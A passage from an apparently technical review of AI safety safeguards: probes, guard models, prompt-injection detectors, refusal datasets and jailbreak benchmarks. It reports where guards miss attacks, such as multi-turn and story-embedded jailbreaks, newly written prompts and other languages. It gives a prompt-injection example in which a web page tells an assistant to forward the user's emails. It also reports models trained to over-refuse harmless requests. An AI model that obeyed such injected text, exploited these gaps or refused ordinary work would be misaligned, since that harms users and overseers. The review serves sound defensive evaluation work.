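| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The ten-token design nearly solved the problem of length, but it missed a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and more than 40% of the new jailbreaks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had hidden an attack inside a story. A developer who tested the design only on long prompts would have overestimated how well it detects attacks.

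Training data affected performance on long prompts as much as architecture did. Adding long examples cut the attention probe's miss rate from 88% to 1.3%, but training then took 22 times the resources because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable architecture and varied training data to work on many kinds of input. However, only 41 of the 3,175 training prompts they list were attacks over several turns, which may help explain the weak results on such attacks.

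They also combined the probe with the prompted classifier. The probe handles the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies only prompts with intermediate scores. The combination had its lowest overall error when the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. This error was lower than either classifier achieved alone, although the margins of error were wide. Such a combination cannot catch an attack that the probe confidently scores low, because Flash never receives it.

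Google used these findings when it added probes against misuse to the public versions of Gemini. The main experiments covered only Gemini 2.5 Flash. Based on the evidence from open models, Google would have to recheck the probes' thresholds with each new version, even if the probes still handled long prompts well.

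## Guard models used in new languages and on unfamiliar prompts

Unlike a probe, a guard model can stay in place when developers update the chat model it protects, but its accuracy still depends on the kind of text it screens. Developers train a guard on examples that follow one content policy, in particular languages and styles. In tests from 2025 and 2026, accuracy fell sharply when any of these changed. One leading guard caught about 90% of harmful prompts from public collections but only about a third of newly written ones. Another flagged most of the harmless prompts in two groups of languages, even though its training data had covered them.

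### How a guard model learns a policy

Most guard models are general language models that developers have trained further on labelled examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the report on Astroware AI's guard model, compares the main ones. Meta trained Llama Guard on collected prompts and answers that annotators had sorted into risk categories. The Allen Institute for AI added adversarial prompts to the training data for WildGuard, which also recognises when a model has refused a request. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on both collected and synthetic examples and gave it a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe.

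These guards write their label as text. As with reward models, the training loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, here that of the correct label. If x is the text to judge and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the correct label, training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

This loss rewards any feature of the text that predicts the label, including features unrelated to harm. In an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated only the harmful examples into other languages. The guard then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty, because all the Chinese text in its training data was harmful.

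A team that installs a guard also adopts the policy behind its labels. HaloGuard's policy covers requests for dangerous help, so the guard does not flag a user who only swears at the chatbot. RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic text, counts such insults as harmful. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested several guards on the English part of RTP-LX. Llama Guard 3 8B reached an F1 of 49.5, compared with 97.3 for NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard V2. Since both were tested in English, a change of language cannot explain the gap, but it could come from different definitions of harm.

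### Newly written prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but also the largest drop, from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones.

Comparing accuracy exaggerates some of the falls because 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set. The share of harmful prompts caught is a fairer comparison. The table shows this share, calculated from Young's totals, with a range because he does not report results for the ten harmless new prompts separately.

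| Guard | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new | Harmless passed, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% → 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 64.8% → 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% | 89.8% |
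| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% → 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% → 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% | 95.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 97.3% |

Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell 26 points, but it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 had large drops on both measures.

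Young argues that buyers should judge guard models mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests Granite Guardian 3.2 or Llama Guard 3 1B because their accuracy fell least. But both mishandled about a third of harmless prompts. Granite Guardian 3.3 would be the better choice for most applications. Its accuracy fell more, but it caught nearly as many new attacks and mishandled only 12% of harmless prompts.

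Contamination could explain part of the drops in performance. Many of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, so guard developers had years to train on them, deliberately or not. Young acknowledges that his results cannot prove this. The new prompts also differ in kind, since more than half present a request as research or business. In one, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access a company's vendor database. Another asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many content policies would allow. Young counts a guard as wrong if it allows such a prompt, so some of the measured failures are disagreements about policy. Testing guards on new prompts that ask for harmful help as bluntly as the public ones do would help separate the two explanations, because a contaminated guard should still miss more of the new prompts than of the public ones.

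Public tests have similar labelling problems. The HaloGuard team reviewed 1,420 of its guard's apparent errors on English tests and judged that 77% of the supposedly harmful prompts the guard had missed were harmless, such as a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". The team applied its own policy, which favoured its guard, but the review shows how much a miss rate can depend on who wrote the labels.

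Some of Young's results also depend on how he ran the guards. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on which of seven instruction templates surrounded the prompt, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point. Llama Guard 3's low detection rate in Young's tests is hard to reconcile with its F1 of 88.3 on the plain requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark, which *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) reports. The difference may arise because most of Young's public harmful prompts were jailbreaks collected from users.

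Two guards sometimes wrote a conversational answer instead of a label, a failure that an accuracy score does not capture. Nemotron did this in 13.6% of cases and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained the harmful material that the guard was supposed to block, such as a finished disinformation article. An application that only searches the guard's output for the word "unsafe" could treat such an answer as approval.

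### A prompt-injection detector tested on harmful requests

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even sharper contrast. A detector from the company ProtectAI scored an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the study, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They conclude that the detector had memorised known attacks and could not recognise new ones.

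A mismatch between the detector's purpose and the test explains the zero better than memorisation does. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes ProtectAI's model as a prompt-injection detector. Prompt injection is text that tries to override an application's instructions, such as a line on a web page that tells an AI assistant to forward the user's emails. The 50-prompt test included such attacks. The JailbreakBench set contains 100 plain harmful requests, such as requests to write malware, and 100 harmless ones. A request for malware breaks most content policies, but it doesn't try to override anything. The detector flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, much as a working injection detector should. It may still have memorised old attacks, but only a test with newly written injections could show that.

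Neves and colleagues describe the zero as the best F1 at any threshold. That cannot be right, because flagging all 200 prompts would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. The zero must come from a fixed threshold. Their detector, GuardNet, reached an F1 of 0.714 on the same prompts, only slightly better than flagging everything, and it flagged 53% of the harmless ones.

A team that used ProtectAI's detector as a general filter for harmful requests would see almost no false alarms and might take this as a sign of quality. The team could discover the mistake within minutes by running a dozen plainly harmful requests through the detector.

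### What translation does to a safety test

Few safety tests are first written in a language other than English, so researchers usually translate an English test and keep its labels. PolyGuardPrompts, a widely used example, has about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 17 languages. It combines machine translations of items from WildGuard's English data, which people verified, with real conversations in other languages.

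Translation can make a harmful prompt harmless without changing its label. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations in MultiJail, another multilingual test. They found notable problems in 11%. A request to hot-wire a car had become a request to warm a car, and one about drugging a drink had become one about stealing a drink. A guard that correctly allows these prompts loses points. Some prompts were harmless before translation, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

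Joshi and colleagues addressed this problem in their training data by translating each item back into English and keeping it only if an English guard gave the original English and the back-translation the same label. This check can catch mistranslations like the one about warming a car, but it cannot add slang, slurs or local crimes that no English prompt mentions.

The HaloGuard paper reports that translation by language models also changes style, turning slang and terse messages into polished prose, and that the models sometimes refuse to translate harmful text. An English keyword filter missed one refusal in Swahili, which entered the data labelled as harmless. For some languages, checking translations is as hard as producing them. In a trial with Amharic, a language model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found to be accurate.

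### Results by language

Joshi and colleagues translated one English test set into eight languages and measured each guard's F1 for harmful prompts. The table shows five of the nine languages.

| Guard | English | Spanish | Hindi | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (trained in English only) | 86.3 | 69.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 (trained in nine languages) | 86.5 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 85.4 | 84.1 |
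| PolyGuard-Qwen (trained in 17 languages) | 86.3 | 85.5 | 82.1 | 85.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 77.4 | 73.0 | 70.9 | 70.6 | 68.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, without reasoning | 85.2 | 82.0 | 70.1 | 77.8 | 46.3 |

The two Nemotron guards use the same underlying model, and their almost equal English scores do not predict the large difference between them in Japanese. The English-only guard fails mostly by missing harm. On XSafety, another multilingual test, it caught 70% of harmful prompts in English and 11% in Japanese.

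A guard model trained in a few languages can work well in many others. Joshi and colleagues trained guards on 2 to 12 languages and tested each on the same 17. Training on English and Hindi alone gave an average F1 of 79.1 for prompts. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised it to 84.3, and adding eight more languages raised it by only one more point. These averages include the training languages, but 13 of the 17 were new to the four-language guard. Even if that guard had scored 87 in its four training languages, it would have averaged about 83.5 in the others. This is strong evidence of transfer, though mostly to languages with plenty of text for the underlying model to learn from, such as Italian and Korean, and with test items from the same English collection as the training data.

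A guard model that works well across languages can still do poorly on new styles of prompt. The multilingual Nemotron guard in the table caught only 19–26% of Young's new prompts, all of which were in English.

Bansal and Mishra trained a small guard, CREST, on 13 languages and tested it on benchmarks machine-translated into 11 others with much less available text, including Hausa, Pashto and Javanese. The larger version's average F1 was 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in the 11 languages. These averages probably overstate its performance, because two of the six benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, consist only of harmful requests, and a guard that flagged everything would score 100 on them. On JailbreakBench, which also includes harmless requests, F1 fell from 78.1 in English to 68.6 in Thai.

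CREST did worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection labelled by local cultural norms, where the larger version scored only 56.8. Bansal and Mishra attribute this partly to their reliance on translated data. But WalledGuard, an English-only guard, scored 67.4, which suggests that scores on this test depend more on cultural knowledge than on how many languages a guard covers.

HaloGuard's training data covered 46 languages, but its results show that training on a language does not guarantee a usable guard in that language. The table gives the error rates of the smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter version in a multilingual test.

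| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 87.1 |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% | 89.8 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 86.4 |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 85.9 |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 66.2 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 66.6 |

The overall averages match the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts. If those are the languages used, "Indic" here means only Hindi and "Southeast Asian" only Thai. HaloGuard's main failure is blocking too much, the opposite of the English-only Nemotron guard's main failure. An F1 score alone would not show this difference. Perspective also flagged too much in German, a language it officially supported, but people using HaloGuard in Hindi would notice the problem sooner because it would block most of their ordinary requests.

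*HaloGuard 1.0* compares these rates with an English false positive rate of 4.3% from other tests, which makes every language look far worse than English. On the same test, the English rate is 22.1%, and most language groups are close to it. The paper attributes the Indic and Southeast Asian results partly to a shortage of harmful examples, which made up 28.7% and 30.1% of the training data for those languages. But the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, and the guard worked about as well there as in English, so the cause remains unknown. A version with 4 billion parameters still flagged 60.7% of harmless Indic prompts and 52.6% of harmless Southeast Asian prompts.

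The test may also be less independent of the training data than the report suggests. The team says the two share no English source, but it lists 49,550 WildGuard records among the training sources, and PolyGuardPrompts is translated from WildGuard's data. The test and training data are likely to overlap in style even if no single item appears in both.

### Chat models that refuse less in English

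A guard usually protects a chat model that has also learned to refuse harmful requests, and the guard and the chat model can be weak in different languages. Zhang and colleagues tested only chat models. They used MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages and sent each prompt ten times in each language to 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. GPT-5.2 judged the roughly 1.9 million answers.

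To separate a model's weakness from a hard prompt or a bad translation, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing:

P(safe answer) = σ(α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ converts any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, and τ is the further difficulty it adds to this one. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. If α is 1, θ is 2 and the other terms are zero, the model answers safely 88% of the time. If τ rises to 1.5 for a Thai version of the prompt, the rate drops to 62%, and researchers should inspect that translation before they attribute the drop to the model. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but six of the 50 most extreme values came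 from severe mistranslations.

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model was more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Incomprehension explains little of this difference, since the team found it in only 2.2% of the Grok answers it checked. The 22 cases are not all independent, however, because the configurations are 16 base models run at different sampling settings. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were also more vulnerable in English, but this group included eight GPT configurations that were not in the first group and lacked eight Grok ones that were. Some models are therefore more vulnerable in English, but which ones depends partly on the test, so a developer cannot assume that a chat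 model most needs a guard's help outside English.

### Agents' tool calls

AI agents send emails, run commands and change files through tool calls, and developers have reused chat guards to check these actions. *ToolSafe* (2026) measured how well this works on TS-Bench, where the guard judges individual tool calls. The table gives F1 on the three parts of the test, with the share of unsafe calls caught in brackets.

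| Guard | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 86.4 (81.3%) | 24.8 (15.5%) | 33.3 (21.9%) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 86.3 (85.0%) | 13.6 (7.6%) | 3.2 (1.7%) |
| TS-Guard, built for tool calls | 90.2 (97.0%) | 94.8 (93.9%) | 86.2 (89.5%) |

On the first part of the test, the chat guards came close to the purpose-built guard. On the third, Qwen3Guard missed more than 98% of unsafe calls, yet its accuracy was 70.6% because most calls were safe. The team that built the test also built TS-Guard, which probably gives that guard some advantage, but this cannot explain why the chat guards did much worse on the other two parts than on the first.

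A chat guard is built to detect harmful wording, but an unsafe action may contain none. For example, the same command to delete a folder could be a routine step the user asked for or a destructive one prompted by a malicious web page. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) notes that some risks emerge only across several steps, so a guard that checks one message at a time lacks the information to detect them.

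The way researchers adapt chat guards to agents can also increase false alarms. *AgentDoG* (2026) fed each guard one turn at a time and counted the whole task as unsafe if the guard flagged any exchange between the user and the agent. Under this rule, longer harmless tasks are more likely to be flagged. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, independently of one another, it will flag about 39% of harmless tasks with 50 exchanges. A developer who moves a chat guard to an agent would therefore have to measure false alarms per task, even if they already know the guard's rate per message.

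## Refusal and harmlessness data reused on later models

A guard model is a separate model that blocks harmful requests to a chat model, while refusal data teach the chat model to decline them itself. The prompts in refusal data become outdated slowly, since a request for bomb-making instructions is as useful for training today as it was in 2022. The answers become outdated faster because they come from a particular model, and a later model trained on them also learns that model's style and mistakes. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, reused refusals made newer models decline harmless requests and sometimes lose much of their ability to reason.

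### How Anthropic collected the Helpful and Harmless data

The best-studied example is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, that offered two answers at each turn. In the helpfulness half, workers asked for help and picked the better answer. In the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer, and the conversation continued from there. The dataset labels the other answer as preferred. Anthropic did not define harm because it wanted workers to use their own ideas of it.

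The dataset has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic collected many of the helpfulness comparisons with improved models, but 42,000 of the harmlessness comparisons came from its first model, which had not been trained on human preferences. When Anthropic published its paper, it already had newer models than the one that produced most of the harmlessness data.

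Anthropic collected the data to train reward models, which it then used to train an assistant. Bai and colleagues reported that their researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because workers always steered towards the worse answer, the data show what a model should avoid but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Some early models trained on the data recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers choose the better answer instead.

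Many developers used the data unchanged. By 2024, the paper had more than 1,000 citations, and developers had trained over 200 public models on the dataset.

### The 2024 audit

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read 4,200 of the preferred answers in the harmlessness half. Of these, 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5%, the model failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. Only one person labelled each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but acceptable answers were clearly a small minority.

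The team then trained three small models on the data and tested them on XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble unsafe ones. Models trained only on the helpfulness half refused almost nothing. The table shows refusals after training on the whole dataset and on a version without prompts that mention any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

| Model | Whole dataset: safe prompts refused | Whole dataset: unsafe prompts refused | No identity terms: safe prompts refused | No identity terms: unsafe prompts refused |
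|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 33.7% | 61.2% | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 44.2% | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 62.5% | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The data taught the models to refuse, but it also taught them to refuse harmless requests. The figures probably overstate the gain in safety, because Chehbouni and colleagues counted any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and the trained models often wrote that they were sorry but did not understand. The models had learned this reply from the failed answers in the data.

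Over-refusal varied with the group mentioned in the prompt. In a version of XSTest that inserted different identity terms into the same prompts, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness half of HH, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness half, so a model can learn to treat some groups as a sign of danger. Removing prompts with identity terms from the training data reduced refusals for almost every group, which supports this explanation. But it also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts, so part of the change may come from having less safety data. The team chose old models because they had no earlier safety training. The results are therefore better evidence of what HH teaches than of what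 it would do to a chat model that already refuses well.

Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the HH dataset. Fewer than half were about safety. Most either used HH to compare methods of learning from preferences or cited it as background. Half of the papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Chehbouni and colleagues found that researchers had come to treat this trade-off as an unavoidable part of making models safe, though Bai and colleagues had traced some of it to how they collected their data.

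### What cleaning can repair

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, tried to correct the labels. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers four times without regard to the original label. A pair was consistent if GPT-4 chose the originally preferred answer at least three times, reversed if it chose the other at least three times, and vague if it split two to two. They kept the consistent and reversed pairs but removed the vague ones, those with a toxic preferred answer, and those with identical or empty answers. Some reward models from earlier research agreed with the cleaned harmlessness labels about half the time, although this measures agreement with GPT-4, not with people.

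Relabeling cannot fix a pair of answers in which neither is a good refusal. If one answer is evasive and the other is rude, a correct label still rewards evasion. In 2022, the evasive answer could be better than what the model would otherwise have written, but a current chat model may already write something better than either answer.

Bai and colleagues noted that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. Developers now also test for over-refusal, so the same reply to a harmless question counts as a failure. HH also contains no reasoning steps, which became a problem once developers began to build reasoning models that write a long chain of thought before they answer.

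### Direct refusals on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how training on chat-style refusals affects a reasoning model. To make a dataset they call DirectRefusal, they took 1,000 harmful questions with short refusals from an existing dataset and put the same brief thought before every refusal. For comparison, they used 1,000 examples from SafeChain, in which a DeepSeek-R1 model reasons at length before it answers. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen, on each set.

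| Model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it reduced the model's reasoning performance by more than reasoning training had raised it. A team that measured only safety would have chosen direct refusals, especially because the training took just ten minutes on eight processors. The team would have had no reason to expect the loss from earlier evidence. Bai and colleagues had found that harmlessness training left their larger models as capable as before or slightly better, but they used reinforcement learning on models that did not reason at length.

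Training on SafeChain reduced accuracy less in a model related to the one that generated the dataset. Scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell by one percentage point for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, compared with seven for s1.1-32B and eight for LIMO, another reasoning model built on Qwen. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on familiar answers harms a model's performance less. But the distilled model's safety also improved less, and its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

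*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller loss of reasoning on the newer Qwen3 models. The 8-billion-parameter version's reasoning score rose from 76.1% to 78.0% after DirectRefusal training. The smaller loss may be because Lee and colleagues trained only LoRA weights added to the model, whereas Huang and colleagues retrained the whole model. But the 8-billion-parameter version still refused 37.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 0.4%, and the smallest version refused 83.6%.

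Training on the SafeChain dataset made Qwen3 8B less safe, raising its share of harmful answers on the StrongREJECT benchmark from 4.5% to 39.0%. Before this training, the model already refused nearly all of these requests, and the dataset's answers seem to have replaced its own safer responses. A developer who reuses safety data on a model that is already fairly safe therefore has to check that the training has not made it less safe.

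By 2026 developers could choose among several refusal datasets made for reasoning models, which *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reviews. Published over-refusal rates for these datasets vary widely. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model refused 36.4% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on one of them, STAR-1. Lee and colleagues report 2.4% for the same dataset and model. The two studies found similar rates before training (1.6% and 1.2%), so the difference probably comes from how each study trained the model. An over-refusal rate measured under one training method therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate for the same data under another.

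### The same refusals in the model's own words

If unfamiliar wording causes the loss of reasoning, rewording the data should reduce that loss. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the target model rephrase each reasoning trace and refusal before training it on them. They kept the original if the rephrased text was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it. The table shows the results for s1.1-7B. Safety is the average share of safe answers on three tests.

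| Training data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, reworded | Safety, original wording | Safety, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewording recovered about three quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal but slightly reduced safety. With STAR-1 it recovered only a fifth, so wording cannot fully explain the loss. QLoRA, a lighter training method, looked better still, raising safety to 98.7% with reworded refusals and leaving reasoning intact at 59.2%. However, the comparison run with the original wording had exactly the same safety scores as the untrained model. This suggests that the run barely changed the model, so it provides little evidence about the benefit of rewording.

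After training on only ten examples from any of the three datasets, s1.1-7B gave safe answers 88 to 98% of the time. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model could already identify harmful requests and only had to be prompted to act on that ability. Teaching it when not to refuse took more data. After training on the full R1-ACT set, in which the model first assesses whether a request is harmful, it refused 18.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. After training on just ten examples from that set, all of them harmful requests, it refused 56.2%.

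### Refusals in other languages

In a survey cited in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026), 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only. To test whether English refusals protect a model in other languages, the researchers took two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had disabled and trained them with DPO on either 2,889 English preference pairs or the same number in each of 12 European languages. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully.

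| Training data | 8B, six major languages | 8B, six smaller languages | 70B, six major languages | 70B, six smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English data alone are not enough. Their results for the 70B model support this: after English-only training, it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian. But in the smaller languages, the 8B model did better with English data alone than with the 12-language set. That set was also twelve times as large as the English one, which may explain part of its advantage on the 70B model. Both models had learned to refuse before someone disabled the behaviour, and restoring it may be easier than teaching it for the first time.

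Transfer to more distant languages was less reliable. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. On the MultiJail test, harmful answers fell from 22.2% to 8.9% in Bengali, but they stayed near 95% in Swahili and rose from 19.7% to 35.9% in Javanese. Results in Javanese improved slightly on a second test. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) similarly reports that safety data in widely used languages do not carry over reliably without some data in the target language.

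Existing refusals can be translated to get such data, but Qin and colleagues warn that answers in each language are expensive to produce and prone to translation errors. Mistranslated prompts spoil tests of guard models, and they also cause problems in training. If a harmful request becomes harmless in translation but keeps its refusal, training on the pair makes the model more likely to over-refuse. Krasnodębska and colleagues avoided translated answers by having a Llama model write refusals directly in each language. All 1,200 refusals checked by hand were valid.

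Qin and colleagues use the model's own answers instead of stored ones. They give a model the request in both English and, say, Javanese, and tell it to reason in English and answer in Javanese. They then train a copy that is given only the Javanese request to match the first model's word probabilities. This method still needs translated requests.

### Tracing a loss of safety to single examples

Ordinary training data can also weaken refusals that a model has already learned, even if no example looks harmful. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, look for the responsible examples by computing each one's gradient, the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. If g(z) is the gradient of example z and g(u) that of an unsafe answer u, the basic score is

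score(z, u) = g(z) · g(u)

A high score means that training on z moves the model in a similar direction to training on the unsafe answer. Full gradients are too large to store for every example, so the team used only those from the last four blocks of a small Qwen model and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. They could then process all 939,343 examples of the Tulu 3 fine-tuning data in about an hour on eight processors.

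Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples that a gradient method scored highest against a collection of unsafe answers, then trained three small models on the rest. The success rate of an automated jailbreak attack fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for OLMo. Removing the 20% whose text a language model judged least safe made almost no difference. The gradient method removed many examples with failed Python runs and arithmetic told as a story, which no content filter would be expected to flag. Reddy and colleagues stress that they have not shown that these features cause the loss of safety.

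The study did not examine refusal data, but its method could be applied to them. A developer could use needless refusals instead of unsafe answers as the reference set, look for the pairs in an old dataset that teach over-refusal, and remove only those pairs.

### New answers to old prompts

Old refusal data are most useful for a model that has had no safety training, as the audit's GPT-2 experiment shows. HH is also still a convenient common test for comparing preference-learning methods, as long as the results aren't taken as evidence of safety. For a model that can already identify harmful content, developers can keep the old prompts and replace the answers.

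Lee and colleagues reused SafeChain's prompts with responses written by the model being trained. They put an instruction before each harmful prompt saying that it was harmful and that the model should refuse, then trained the model on its own reasoning and refusals with the instruction removed. They also included the model's normal answers to harmless prompts. Qwen3 8B's harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 35.1% to 9.1%, its over-refusal rate was 1.2%, and its reasoning score rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. For the smallest Qwen3 model, generating the data took 27 minutes and training took 2.6 hours.

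The new answers suit only the model that wrote them. Qwen3 1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when Lee and colleagues trained it on answers from a DeepSeek-R1 model of similar size. Removing the reasoning from the refusals made an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model less safe and worse at reasoning, although it made the smallest Qwen3 model slightly safer.

The safety gains may be somewhat overstated because Llama Guard 3 both filtered the new training answers and graded the trained models on harmful requests. The same circularity affected Perspective.

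## Jailbreak collections and automated judges that age

Developers who have trained a model to refuse harmful requests usually test it with a reused collection of jailbreak prompts and a reused judge that scores the model's answers. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. An old collection tends to make a system look safer than it is, because developers already know the prompts. A judge used on unfamiliar answers can count too many or too few attacks as successful, and it can make the safer of two systems look more dangerous.

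### What an old collection measures

Published jailbreaks become less effective because developers train models and filters on them, sometimes unknowingly. Such training may also explain why the guard models Young tested did worse on newly written prompts.

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) compared old and new prompts on the same models. Harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded 18.4% of the time, and combining those requests with a published set of user-written jailbreaks raised the rate to 27.4%. The team then used existing attack programs to generate new prompts and kept the ones that worked best on four small models. These succeeded 81.8% of the time on other models. Much of that increase came from the selection, since a random sample of the new prompts succeeded 53.1% of the time. Age is an imperfect guide to strength, because WildJailbreaks, a collection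 from 2024, still succeeded 63.2% of the time.

A falling success rate on known attacks is hard to interpret. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models generally resisted them better. They take this as a sign of improved safety training, but the result would look the same if developers had only trained the newer models against these particular methods. Testing models on attacks devised after their release would help separate the two explanations.

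Faulty items can also make a system look less safe. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) checked ten supposedly forbidden political prompts from a large jailbreak study against OpenAI's policy. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, but a model that answered those two helpfully would have counted as jailbroken.

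### Ten months of jailbreaks from 2023

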